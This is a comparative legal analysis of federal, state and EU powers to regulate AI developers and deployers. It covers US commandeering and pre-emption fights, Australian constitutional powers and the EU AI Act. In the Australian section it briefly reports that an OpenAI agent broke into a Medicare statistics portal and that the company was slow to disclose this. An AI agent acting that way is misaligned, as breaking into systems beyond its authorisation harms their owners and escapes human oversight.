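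Federal limits on when police may use a technology are harder to justify. Friedman and colleagues think that if Congress told police not to use facial recognition for minor offences, the current Supreme Court might call that commandeering in light of *Printz*, partly because it would make policing slower and more expensive. The objection would be that Congress was dictating how a state enforces its own criminal law. But a ban on use would not require officers to administer anything, and *Reno* upheld a ban of a kind. Friedman and colleagues call Congress's power here "less clear", which seems about right.

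They suggest that Congress could get around the problem by writing rules that cover private users as well as police, since shops use facial recognition and homeowners' associations use plate readers. A ban on face-matching systems that perform differently on darker and lighter faces, for example, would bind both police and supermarkets. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar with drones. After Congress told it to deal with police users, it issued rules that treated police and private users the same way. Many federal privacy statutes restrict all users and then exempt the police, so police would have trouble claiming that the statutes single them out. Congress could also deny federal database access to police forces that ignore federal rules, because face-matching tools need a database of faces to search.

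Regulating the product has an advantage beyond these workarounds, because a duty on the seller commands no state and so can't be commandeering, even if police forces are the only customers. Congress could therefore probably turn some rules about the circumstances of use into rules about design, for example by requiring face-matching software to ask for the offence under investigation and refuse to search for shoplifters. An officer could get around such a rule by entering a different offence, because the software can't check whether the entry is true.

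The larger obstacle may be political, because federal agencies use the same surveillance tools. Friedman and colleagues observe that federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies have often been the main opponents of restricting these tools.

### States and the federal government's suppliers

A state has almost no direct power over how a federal agency uses AI. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which struck down Maryland's tax on the Bank of the United States, the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress consents. Lawyers call this intergovernmental immunity.

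A state could instead regulate the agency's suppliers, which are private companies with offices, employees and contracts there. Courts have blocked this kind of indirect regulation more firmly here than anywhere else.

*United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned Hanford, an extraordinarily contaminated former nuclear weapons site that federal contractors are cleaning up. Washington State had, understandably, made it easier for the contractors' workers to claim compensation for illnesses by presuming that certain diseases came from the job. The Supreme Court unanimously held the law invalid because it covered only people who worked for the federal government's contractors there, and the federal government would bear the cost of the claims. A state may not discriminate against the federal government or those who deal with it.

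That leaves the question of laws that treat everyone alike. California's AB 32 (2019) banned private detention centres, with some exceptions. The GEO Group, a private prison company, held migrants in the state for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which relied almost entirely on private companies for detention there. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled by eight to three that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE's contractors. The majority reasoned that the ban would let California override the federal government's decision about how to detain people, even though it was formally addressed to companies. The dissenters thought a state could apply its ordinary law to a private business even when the business had a federal customer.

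Later rulings suggest where the limit lies. In 2025 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held by two votes to one that New Jersey could not stop a private company from running an immigration detention centre. The same year the Ninth Circuit let Washington State apply its minimum wage to detainees who worked at a GEO centre for a dollar a day. GEO had to pay more but could keep doing the job ICE hired it for. In 2022 the Seventh Circuit upheld an Illinois law that barred the state's counties from holding detainees for ICE. Counties are part of the state, and under *Printz* a state may refuse to lend its staff and buildings to a federal programme.

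By analogy, a state law telling companies not to sell face-matching software to ICE would fail because it discriminates against the federal government. A ban on private companies running face-matching services for any customer would avoid that problem but could still lose as California did, at least where the agency depends on contractors. A general duty to test such software for bias and publish the results looks more like a minimum wage law. Even then, much would depend on how the state enforced the duty. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a federal construction contractor to obtain a state licence before starting work, because the federal government had its own rules for deciding which contractors were fit. A state would face the same problem if it required AI companies to obtain a licence and refused one to a company that a federal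 agency had chosen.

A state can still forbid its own police from buying such a tool, and it can probably limit the data they share with federal agents.

### What one state can demand of sellers in another

States have full authority over hospitals, employers and police forces inside their borders, so they rely less on imposing duties on sellers than Congress would if it wanted to change how police work. But a state can't easily inspect a company's training methods by regulating hospitals, so states also regulate sellers, most of which have customers across the country.

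The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which implies a limit on the states known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Even when Congress has not acted, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively. For decades businesses also argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct outside the state.

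The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork in the state if the breeding pigs had been kept in cages too small to turn around in. Californians eat a great deal of pork, but the state raises hardly any, so the law mainly affected farmers in states such as Iowa. The Court agreed unanimously that effects outside the state do not by themselves make a law invalid. The producers gave up their best argument when they conceded that California treated its own farmers the same way.

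The challengers lost more narrowly on their other argument, that the law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded its local benefits. Four justices thought they had alleged enough to go to trial. Justice Barrett agreed that the burden could be substantial, but thought judges had no way to weigh it against a moral objection to cruelty. This unusual majority gives little guidance for the next case, in which the benefit might be easier to measure.

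The reasoning in the pork ruling applies well to AI. California regulated how Iowa farmers raise pigs by setting a condition on selling the meat in California, and a state could similarly set conditions on how a company trains the models it sells in that state. But a California law that forbade a Texas company to train a model for customers in Ohio would be much more likely to be struck down, because the Court kept its older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

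The test cases are likely to involve two statutes on frontier models, the most capable general models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The act also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's.

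After a long fight, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have made developers liable for some catastrophes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the later bills in California, New York and Michigan as a shift from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

Neither act binds deployers, except developers that use their own models. A hospital that runs a frontier model in its emergency room has no duties under SB 53. The act covers the hospital's supplier, and only for catastrophic risks, so it does not cover a chatbot giving one patient the wrong dose.

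Both acts probably satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause. They don't favour local companies, and much of what California regulates happens within the state, because several of the leading developers are based there. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, which might cause trouble if the state tried to fine a company with no business there, though it is hard to think of a frontier developer without Californian customers. The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in 2025, applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Publishing one more safety framework also costs little compared with rebuilding pig barns. Companies would have a much better case if two states demanded incompatible training methods, because training a separate model for each state is much harder than keeping Californian pork apart from Ohio pork.

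### Pre-emption as a political choice

The courts are unlikely to strike down the state acts for reaching across borders, so companies that dislike them have a reason to go to Congress. Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means displacing them with its own, but its members changed their minds about doing so several times in eighteen months.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* (2025) reports that a Senate committee, worried about a rule that keeps non-budget matters out of such bills, made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

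A bare moratorium would also have raised a question under *Murphy*, because it would have barred states from legislating while setting no federal rule for companies. Its defenders could have pointed to the statute that bars states from regulating airlines' prices and routes. The *Murphy* Court approved of that statute because it gives airlines a right to be free of such state rules. A similar reading might save a moratorium as it applies to private companies. It seems much less likely to work if a state has restricted only its own police force's use of AI, because there would be no private actor to protect.

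After the Senate vote, President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that the laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The order told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and to consider withholding some broadband money from the states that had them. It also asked for draft legislation that would pre-empt conflicting state laws but not, among other things, those on a state's own procurement and use of AI.

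The order did not displace any state law. A president can't pre-empt state law without a statute or an agency acting under one, and the task force's interstate commerce argument must overcome the pork decision. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 act on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, which imposed duties on both developers and deployers. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing mainly that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a claim unrelated to the division of power between federal and state governments. Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a narrower one in May, so the case did little to settle how far a state can go.

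In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in Congress called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would trade binding requirements on large frontier developers for a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies build AI systems. States could still regulate how the systems are used. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, adds that the draft would not override generally applicable state laws or state regulation of AI after deployment. State rules on companion chatbots would therefore survive, but the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

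This would have used an ordinary statute to give the United States something like Canada's division of powers, with the national legislature regulating sellers and the states regulating users. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) likewise notes that most deployers fell outside the draft's direct scope. Leaving them out is an odd choice for a Congress that has ample power over private deployers, but it avoids a fight with everyone who uses AI. However, if the danger comes from the model itself, a state can't make up for a weak federal seller duty by regulating use. Charlie Bullock made a version of this complaint in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but still thought that its sweeping pre-emption made it "net-negative as written".

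The federal draft also differed from the state acts in scope. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state acts use a revenue test only to identify large developers. A small company that trained a frontier model would thus have had some duties under SB 53 but none under the draft. The draft was broader in another respect, since it counted some safety incidents even if nobody had yet been harmed.

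In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that it would override only new state laws on certain subjects. By November the proposals before Congress had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws altogether:

| Federal text | State rules it would have displaced |
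|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, June 2025 | AI regulation generally, for ten years, in states that took the broadband money |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Rules on how companies build AI systems, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New rules for frontier models on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules |

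*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the change a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three of the latest proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. They would all bind companies that develop frontier models, but their requirements differ considerably.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would evaluate developers' models, without binding federal safety standards. The July version defined catastrophic risk as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators but would be stricter, requiring developers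 to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, so the act would bind even developers that have sold nothing. Officials could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. This comes close to regulating use, but only where the deployer is also the seller. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and Hashim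 and colleagues consider this delay the proposal's biggest problem.

These bills would affect other deployers only by limiting which models they can buy. If the Commerce Department blocked a model, a hospital or a police force could not get it from the developer. If the department allowed the model, the proposals, as their sponsors and reporters describe them, would not require the hospital to check the model's advice or forbid the police to arrest someone based on it. Congress could already regulate private hospitals' use of models under the Commerce Clause, and probably public hospitals' use too. The sponsors are worried about catastrophes that begin with the model, so it makes sense for them to regulate the developer. But this focus leaves everyday misuse to the states, and any state may decide to do nothing.

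None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no AI bill that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities. New York's act will take effect two days earlier, on January 1.

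## Australia: national power over corporations, weaker power over state governments

Australia's Constitution, like the American one, lists the subjects on which the national (Commonwealth) Parliament may legislate and leaves the rest to the states. Policing and public hospitals are mostly state responsibilities. But the list includes corporations, and most businesses of any size are corporations, so the Commonwealth can regulate a company that reads scans with AI much more easily than Canada's Parliament can. A valid Commonwealth law also overrides any inconsistent state law.

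Four of the listed powers, all in section 51, matter most for AI:

| Power | What Parliament may regulate | An AI rule it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations, s. 51(xx) | Foreign corporations, and Australian trading or financial ones | A duty on a private hospital company to answer its sepsis alarms |
| Trade, s. 51(i) | Trade with other countries and between states | A ban on importing untested diagnostic software |
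| Communications, s. 51(v) | Postal, telegraphic, telephonic "and other like services" | Safety duties on an online chatbot |
| External affairs, s. 51(xxix) | Matters outside Australia, and the carrying out of treaties | A privacy rule that binds individuals as well as companies |

The trade power is narrower than its American counterpart. The High Court, Australia's highest, has refused to treat trade within a state as federal merely because it affects the wider economy. But Parliament can regulate the trade that the power does cover for almost any purpose. In *Murphyores* (1976) the Court let a federal minister consider the environmental damage from mining when deciding whether to allow exports of mineral sands from Fraser Island, although Queensland was responsible for regulating mining there. The federal government could probably also consider how hospitals would use an AI product when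 deciding whether to license its import.

The communications power covers users too. Federal criminal law already punishes people who use a phone or internet service to menace someone, or to share sexual deepfakes without consent. Parliament could probably forbid some uses of a cloud-hosted model under the same power, but it is less clear that the power would cover a downloaded model running on someone's laptop.

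### The Work Choices case

In 2005 Parliament rewrote Australian employment law in the Work Choices Act. Earlier law had rested mainly on a power to settle industrial disputes that extended beyond one state, but this act relied on the corporations power. Five states and two union organisations challenged the act in *New South Wales v Commonwealth of Australia* (2006), and Tasmania and both mainland territories intervened on their side, according to the summary issued with the judgment (High Court of Australia, 2006).

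The states argued that the power covered a company's dealings with outsiders, such as its customers, but not its relations with its own staff. The Court disagreed by five votes to two. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Litigation notes No. 14*, the ruling confirmed Parliament's power to regulate a corporation's activities and functions generally. A law that changes what corporations must or may do is a law about corporations, even when Parliament's real interest is wages. The two dissenters feared that this would let the Commonwealth take over much of what the states had governed.

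A federal rule on how many nurses must answer a sepsis alarm would therefore probably be valid in Australia for any hospital that a company runs, though it would probably be invalid in Canada.

The High Court limited this power in *Dingjan* (1995), when it struck down, by four to three, a provision that let a tribunal rewrite contractors' agreements merely because they related to a corporation's business. Parliament could probably regulate the licence between an AI company and a doctor who uses its software, since the company is a party. It would have a weaker legal basis for regulating everything the doctor then did with the output.

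### Deployers outside the corporations power

That leaves out deployers who aren't corporations, such as sole practitioners, partnerships and state government departments. The position of charities and public bodies is less certain. Bartier Perry's *High Court decision on Work Choices* notes that the Court did not decide which corporations count as "trading or financial". Judges mostly look at whether a body trades substantially, whatever else it does. In 1991 a Federal Court judge treated a large Sydney public hospital as a trading corporation because of its trading income.

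The *Queensland Rail* case (2015) shows that a state can do little to avoid the national power over corporations by declaring that a body is not a corporation. Queensland Rail, which the state created by statute, employed railway staff and supplied them to a related company for a fee. The statute declared that it was not a body corporate, and Queensland argued that its staff therefore remained under state employment law. The High Court held that it was a corporation despite the declaration, because it had its own legal identity, which would continue whoever ran it, and that it was a trading corporation because it sold labour. A state health service with its own legal identity and substantial fee income could easily be a trading corporation too, but a police force or an education department almost certainly isn't.

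### How far Parliament may burden a state

Even when Parliament has a suitable power, it cannot use that power to undermine the states. The High Court inferred this unwritten limit in *Melbourne Corporation* (1947) from Australia's federal structure, which presupposes that the states will continue to govern.

Australia's High Court has limited the national government's power to control states through their suppliers. A federal act barred private banks from doing business with states and their authorities, including city councils, without the federal Treasurer's consent. Although the duty fell on the banks, the Court struck down the ban because it singled out the states and interfered with a service they needed to govern. A federal law that barred sales of face-matching software to state police but allowed sales to everyone else would therefore invite a challenge in Australia. The same law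 would probably survive in the United States.

Later cases have filled in the limit:

- In 1985 the Court struck down a federal act that set up special procedures for industrial disputes in Queensland's electricity authorities, since it treated one state's agencies worse than other employers.
- In *Re Australian Education Union* (1995) it accepted that federal minimum conditions could apply to state employees such as teachers. But the Commonwealth could not dictate how many people a state employed or whom it chose, or set the terms for ministers, senior officials and judges.
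- In *Austin* (2003) it held that a federal tax on judges' pensions could not apply to state judges. Most of the judges treated discrimination as one sign of a more general problem, a law that curtails a state's capacity to function as a government.

An ordinary burden on a state isn't enough to invalidate a federal law. In the *Tasmanian Dam* case (1983), the High Court ruled by four votes to three that Parliament could stop Tasmania's electricity commission from damming a river in a World Heritage area. The state lost a major project but could still govern.

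### A police force and a doctor

If a state police force uses face-matching software, the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* does not apply, because it governs medicines and medical devices. The *Privacy Act 1988* covers federal agencies and many private organisations, but it covers a state authority only if the state asks the federal government to include it.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the internet, gave trials to officers in the Australian Federal Police and several state forces. The federal privacy regulator found that Clearview had breached privacy principles by collecting facial images without consent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, notes that the Privacy Act applies to foreign corporations carrying on business in Australia. The regulator also found against the federal police for failing to assess the tool's privacy risks.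 It had no such authority over the state officers, who came under state privacy rules. In New South Wales, those rules exempt most operational police work.

Parliament could probably go further than it has. The *Racial Discrimination Act 1975* implements a treaty and binds state governments. In 2016 a Federal Court judge found that Queensland police had breached it when responding to a riot on Palm Island that followed an Aboriginal man's death in custody. A general rule on face matching that implemented Australia's treaty obligations on privacy could likewise bind both police and supermarkets. But a rule on how many officers must review each match, or which ones, would be constitutionally much riskier, by analogy with the teachers' case.

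The Privacy Act applies to a self-employed doctor who uses an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Her turnover is probably below $3 million, and most small businesses below that threshold are exempt, but the exemption does not cover anyone who provides a health service and holds health information. The act can apply to her even though she isn't a corporation because Parliament also relied on the external affairs power, citing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

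She must have a lawful basis for recording the patient, keep the information secure and take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. From December 10, 2026, her privacy policy must also disclose any use of software to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect patients. These rules don't require her to check the scribe's suggested diagnosis before acting on it, except as needed to keep accurate records.

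The Therapeutic Goods Act mostly concerns the doctor's supplier. The regulator doesn't treat a scribe that only transcribes as a medical device, but software that proposes a diagnosis probably is one. The company that supplies it would generally have to register it. If the doctor wrote the software herself, the federal act would cover her as an individual mainly when her product crossed a state or national border. Several states apply the act to individuals it would not otherwise cover. The act's definition of supply includes using goods to treat a patient, so Australian law depends less on a sale than Canadian law does.

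Parliament can also bind doctors through its separate power over medical services, though that power does not allow any "civil conscription" of them. In *Wong* (2009), the High Court held that Parliament could penalise doctors who bill Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, for practice that their peers would find unacceptable. Requiring those doctors to read their AI-written notes before signing them would probably be valid too.

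A pending reform would shift responsibility from sellers toward deployers. The Attorney-General's Department sought comments on a draft privacy bill until September 18 (*Privacy Reform*, 2026), and the government hoped to legislate by December, according to Thomson Geer's *A further stage of privacy reform*. The draft distinguishes those who control data from those who process it for them (Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2026). A scribe company that followed a doctor's written instructions would not breach most of the privacy principles, because the law would treat the doctor as having acted. The draft keeps the small business exemption, so a processor working for an exempt shop might have few duties beyond keeping the data secure and being open about how it is handled.

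### From guardrails to frontier models

In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required both developers and deployers to take steps such as managing risks, testing systems, keeping humans in control and giving people a way to challenge decisions. The manufacturing trade body AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) mentions three options for making them law: adapting existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework act that worked through those laws, or writing a single AI act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced a four-week comment period. That November a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) backed the single act and asked the government to list general-purpose models explicitly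 as high-risk.

The government did neither. Husic lost the ministry after the 2025 election, and the National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), relies on existing laws and regulators, with updates to privacy law and security rules for the AI that federal departments use. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) answered the Senate committee by comparing AI to electricity, as Sookman did when questioning Canada's bill.

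Husic has since said that the government was avoiding a confrontation with Donald Trump and Elon Musk, who were already angry about Australia's social media laws. "We just figured we'd duck that fight," he told ABC News (2026). His successor, Tim Ayres, says the shift had nothing to do with the Trump administration, and neither man's explanation involves the Constitution.

The government moved back toward binding rules, although for different people, after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI told the government in September, through a general inbox that staff checked once a day (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026)). On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced duties that would require frontier developers to strengthen security, submit models to independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report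 incidents to a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). Two weeks later Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to protect users from serious harm. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among those covered. Penalties can reach 5 per cent of global revenue, and the law is meant to give people harmed by social media a right to sue (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026)).

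| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, September 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Never became a bill |
| National AI Plan, December 2025 | Nobody directly | Government policy |
| Framework for automated decisions, July 2026 | Federal agencies | In development |
| Frontier AI duties, November 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Announced |
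| Digital Duty of Care, November 2026 | Online services, including chatbots | Parliament has passed it |
| Australian Standards for AI | Large data centres, and others still to be decided | Bill expected in early 2027 |

### Constitution or choice?

Most of the gaps come from policy choices. The corporations power would have supported the guardrails for nearly every AI company and most private deployers, and Parliament could have used its other powers to cover many of the rest. Covering partnerships and sole traders might have required the states to refer powers to the Commonwealth, but the risk of small gaps in an act doesn't justify having no act.

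The Commonwealth has been slow to regulate automated decisions by its own departments, though it needs nobody's permission to do so. Between 2015 and 2019, the federal Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to demand money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A royal commission called in 2023 for a legal framework for automated decisions. Three years later, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed one as something to develop, and only for federal agencies.

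The Constitution explains more of the gap for state police and state departments, because a federal law covering them would have to be general and leave the states room to govern. Politics adds to the difficulty. Albanese planned to seek the premiers' agreement to the new national standards. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear how the standards would treat high-risk uses or fit with the old guardrails. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* calls it a critical question whether the standards will override state rules. The Northern Territory has already complained of federal "overreach", though about gas-fuelled power stations rather than AI in its hospitals.

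The Commonwealth's power over private deployers is clearest in the workplace, because that was the subject of Work Choices. In November 2026 a joint parliamentary committee on AI heard that staff often feel managers impose the technology on them. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before introducing AI tools. Parliament could require this consultation by law.

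## European Union: a market law with excluded areas

The European Union has only the powers that its 27 member states gave it in two treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Neither mentions artificial intelligence, so the Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) relies on two general powers. Article 114 TFEU lets the Union harmonise national laws to create a single market, and most of the AI Act rests on it. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, supports a few rules about police work, such as limits on live face matching in public places.

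The member states have largely kept control of other subjects. Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security remains each state's "sole responsibility", and Article 168(7) TFEU requires the Union to respect the states' responsibility for organising and delivering health care. The Union is therefore rather like the Canadian Parliament, which has power over trade but little over hospitals. But the AI Act puts duties directly on hospitals, employers and police forces that use AI, which makes it the best available test of whether a power over markets must be limited to sellers.

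### How far the market power stretches

In 1998 the Union banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, annulled it in the first *Tobacco Advertising* judgment (C-376/98, 2000). The Court held that the market article gives no general power to regulate the market, and that a law based on it must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. The Union could have banned advertisements in magazines, which cross borders, but banning them on hotel ashtrays and parasols did not help trade. The treaty also forbade the Union to harmonise national laws simply to protect health.

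The judgment still leaves room for health rules, because the Court added that if a law does improve the market, health can be a decisive factor in what the law contains. In 2004 the Court upheld the Union's ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip, everywhere except Sweden, partly because member states had begun to regulate it differently.

A closer parallel to AI regulation is a 2006 EU law that required telecom companies to store records of their customers' calls so that police could consult them later. Ireland argued that the law's real purpose was to fight crime. In 2009 the Court accepted it as a market measure because it regulated the companies and left police access to the records to other laws. The Court annulled the law in 2014 for violating privacy. By the 2009 reasoning, Article 114 could support duties on a company that sells face-matching software,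 but rules for the officers who use it might need another legal basis.

Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which took effect at the end of 2009, provides a legal basis for some rules on police use of AI, because it covers data processing by national authorities when their work falls within Union law. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs in this area, so some of the AI Act's rules on police use do not bind them, but its rules on sellers do.

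### Duties on the people who use AI

The AI Act calls sellers "providers". Its definition of a deployer includes public authorities but leaves out anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare decisions and policing. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that need an independent check before sale, such as many medical devices.

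Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the seller's instructions for use;
- have trained people with enough authority oversee the system;
- feed it suitable data, if the deployer controls the data;
- monitor it, and stop using it and warn the seller if it seems dangerous;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell employees before using it on them, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

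Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

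A sepsis alarm would be high-risk as a medical device, so a hospital using one would have the duties in Article 26 but would not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. A public hospital would have to do one for software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists that use.

The Act is more specific about police. Officers who search recorded footage for a suspect's face must request approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from verifiable facts linked to the offence. Friedman and colleagues feared that the US Supreme Court might treat this kind of rule, which governs the circumstances of use, as commandeering.

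The Union has no equivalent of the American rule against commandeering. As Zenner (2024) explains, the Act relies heavily on member states to apply and enforce it. Each must designate authorities to do so, which Congress could not order Texas to do under *Printz*.

That order can run into another division of powers inside a member state. IEP Berlin's *The AI Act in Germany* (2026) reports that Germany's implementing law leaves the Länder, its federal states, to supervise the AI used by their own authorities. The drafters did this because of the constitutional principle that federal officials should not oversee state authorities. The AI Act still binds state authorities such as the Bavarian police. Each member state also decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities, so a public hospital that ignores Article 26 may face no fine.

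These duties were new for this family of Union laws. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier laws in the family, which cover products such as lifts and measuring instruments, had never put obligations on users after installation or first use.

The Union's best defence is that 27 sets of rules on how employers may use hiring software would split the market for that software, and the Court lets the Union prevent obstacles that are likely to arise. The argument is weaker for a welfare office's impact assessment, which does little for trade. The Court made the same point in 2000 about a ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays. But it tends to look at the aim of a law as a whole, and it has interpreted Article 114 generously since then. The deployer duties would probably survive a challenge.

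The treaty's protection of health care is also weaker than its wording suggests. In *Watts* (2006), which concerned a British patient who had a hip replaced in France, the Court held that the Union could require national health systems to make some adjustments. The AI Act barely approaches this limit, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources in carrying out the human oversight the seller specifies. A hospital must assign a competent person to oversee its sepsis alarm, but the hospital and national law determine how many nurses answer it.

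### Spies, soldiers and their suppliers

Article 2(3) takes an AI system outside the Act in so far as someone sells or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The purpose decides, so the same face-matching program can be inside the Act for one customer and outside it for another. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with the main combinations:

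| Situation | Seller's position | User's position |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells only to an intelligence agency | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A company sells to the police and to an intelligence agency | Must comply | The Act binds the police but not the agency |
| An agency uses a program that a company sold for police work | Had to comply before the sale | Outside the Act |
| The police use a program that a company built for the army | Outside the Act for the army's version | The police must make sure the program complies |

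The exclusion grew during the negotiations. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius record that the 2021 draft by the European Commission, the Union's executive, exempted purely military systems and some international police cooperation. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that the final wording, which also covers national security, emerged in the last stages of the talks, and argues that it contravenes earlier case law.

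The most relevant case is *Privacy International* (C-623/17, 2020). British ministers had ordered telecom companies to give the security and intelligence agencies bulk records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice of the EU held that Union law applied because the orders required private companies to process data, and Union law governs how telecom companies do that. According to the Court's published summary, several governments had argued that Union privacy law could not apply because Article 4(2) made national security their sole responsibility. The Court replied that a state could not put a measure beyond Union law merely by adopting it for national security. It then held that Union law forbids orders to hand over everybody's records indiscriminately. But it accepted that the telecom privacy rules do not apply if a state intercepts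 communications itself, without imposing duties on the companies.

This distinction helps show how much of Article 2(3) the treaties required. They probably required the exclusion for an intelligence agency running its own software, since even under *Privacy International* that would remain mostly a matter for national law. The case for excluding armies is slightly weaker, because in 2021 the Court held that the Union's limits on working time apply to soldiers, except during operations and certain other activities.

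For suppliers, the exclusion looks much more like a political choice. A company that sells software to intelligence agencies is a private business, as the British telecom companies were. The Union had already used its market powers to regulate military goods, through two 2009 directives on how governments buy defence equipment and how companies ship it between member states. Article 346 TFEU lets a state depart from such rules when necessary to protect its essential security interests. The AI Act could have followed this model, with testing duties for sellers and an exception for secret work.

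Besides Article 4(2), Recital 24 justifies the national security exclusion by the agencies' operational needs, and the defence exclusion by the claim that public international law is the more suitable framework. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law centre, found the defence argument in a compromise text from Slovenia, which was then chairing the negotiations between national governments. That argument isn't a strong reason to exclude sellers, because international law obliges many states to review new weapons but puts no general duty on a software company to test what it sells to an army.

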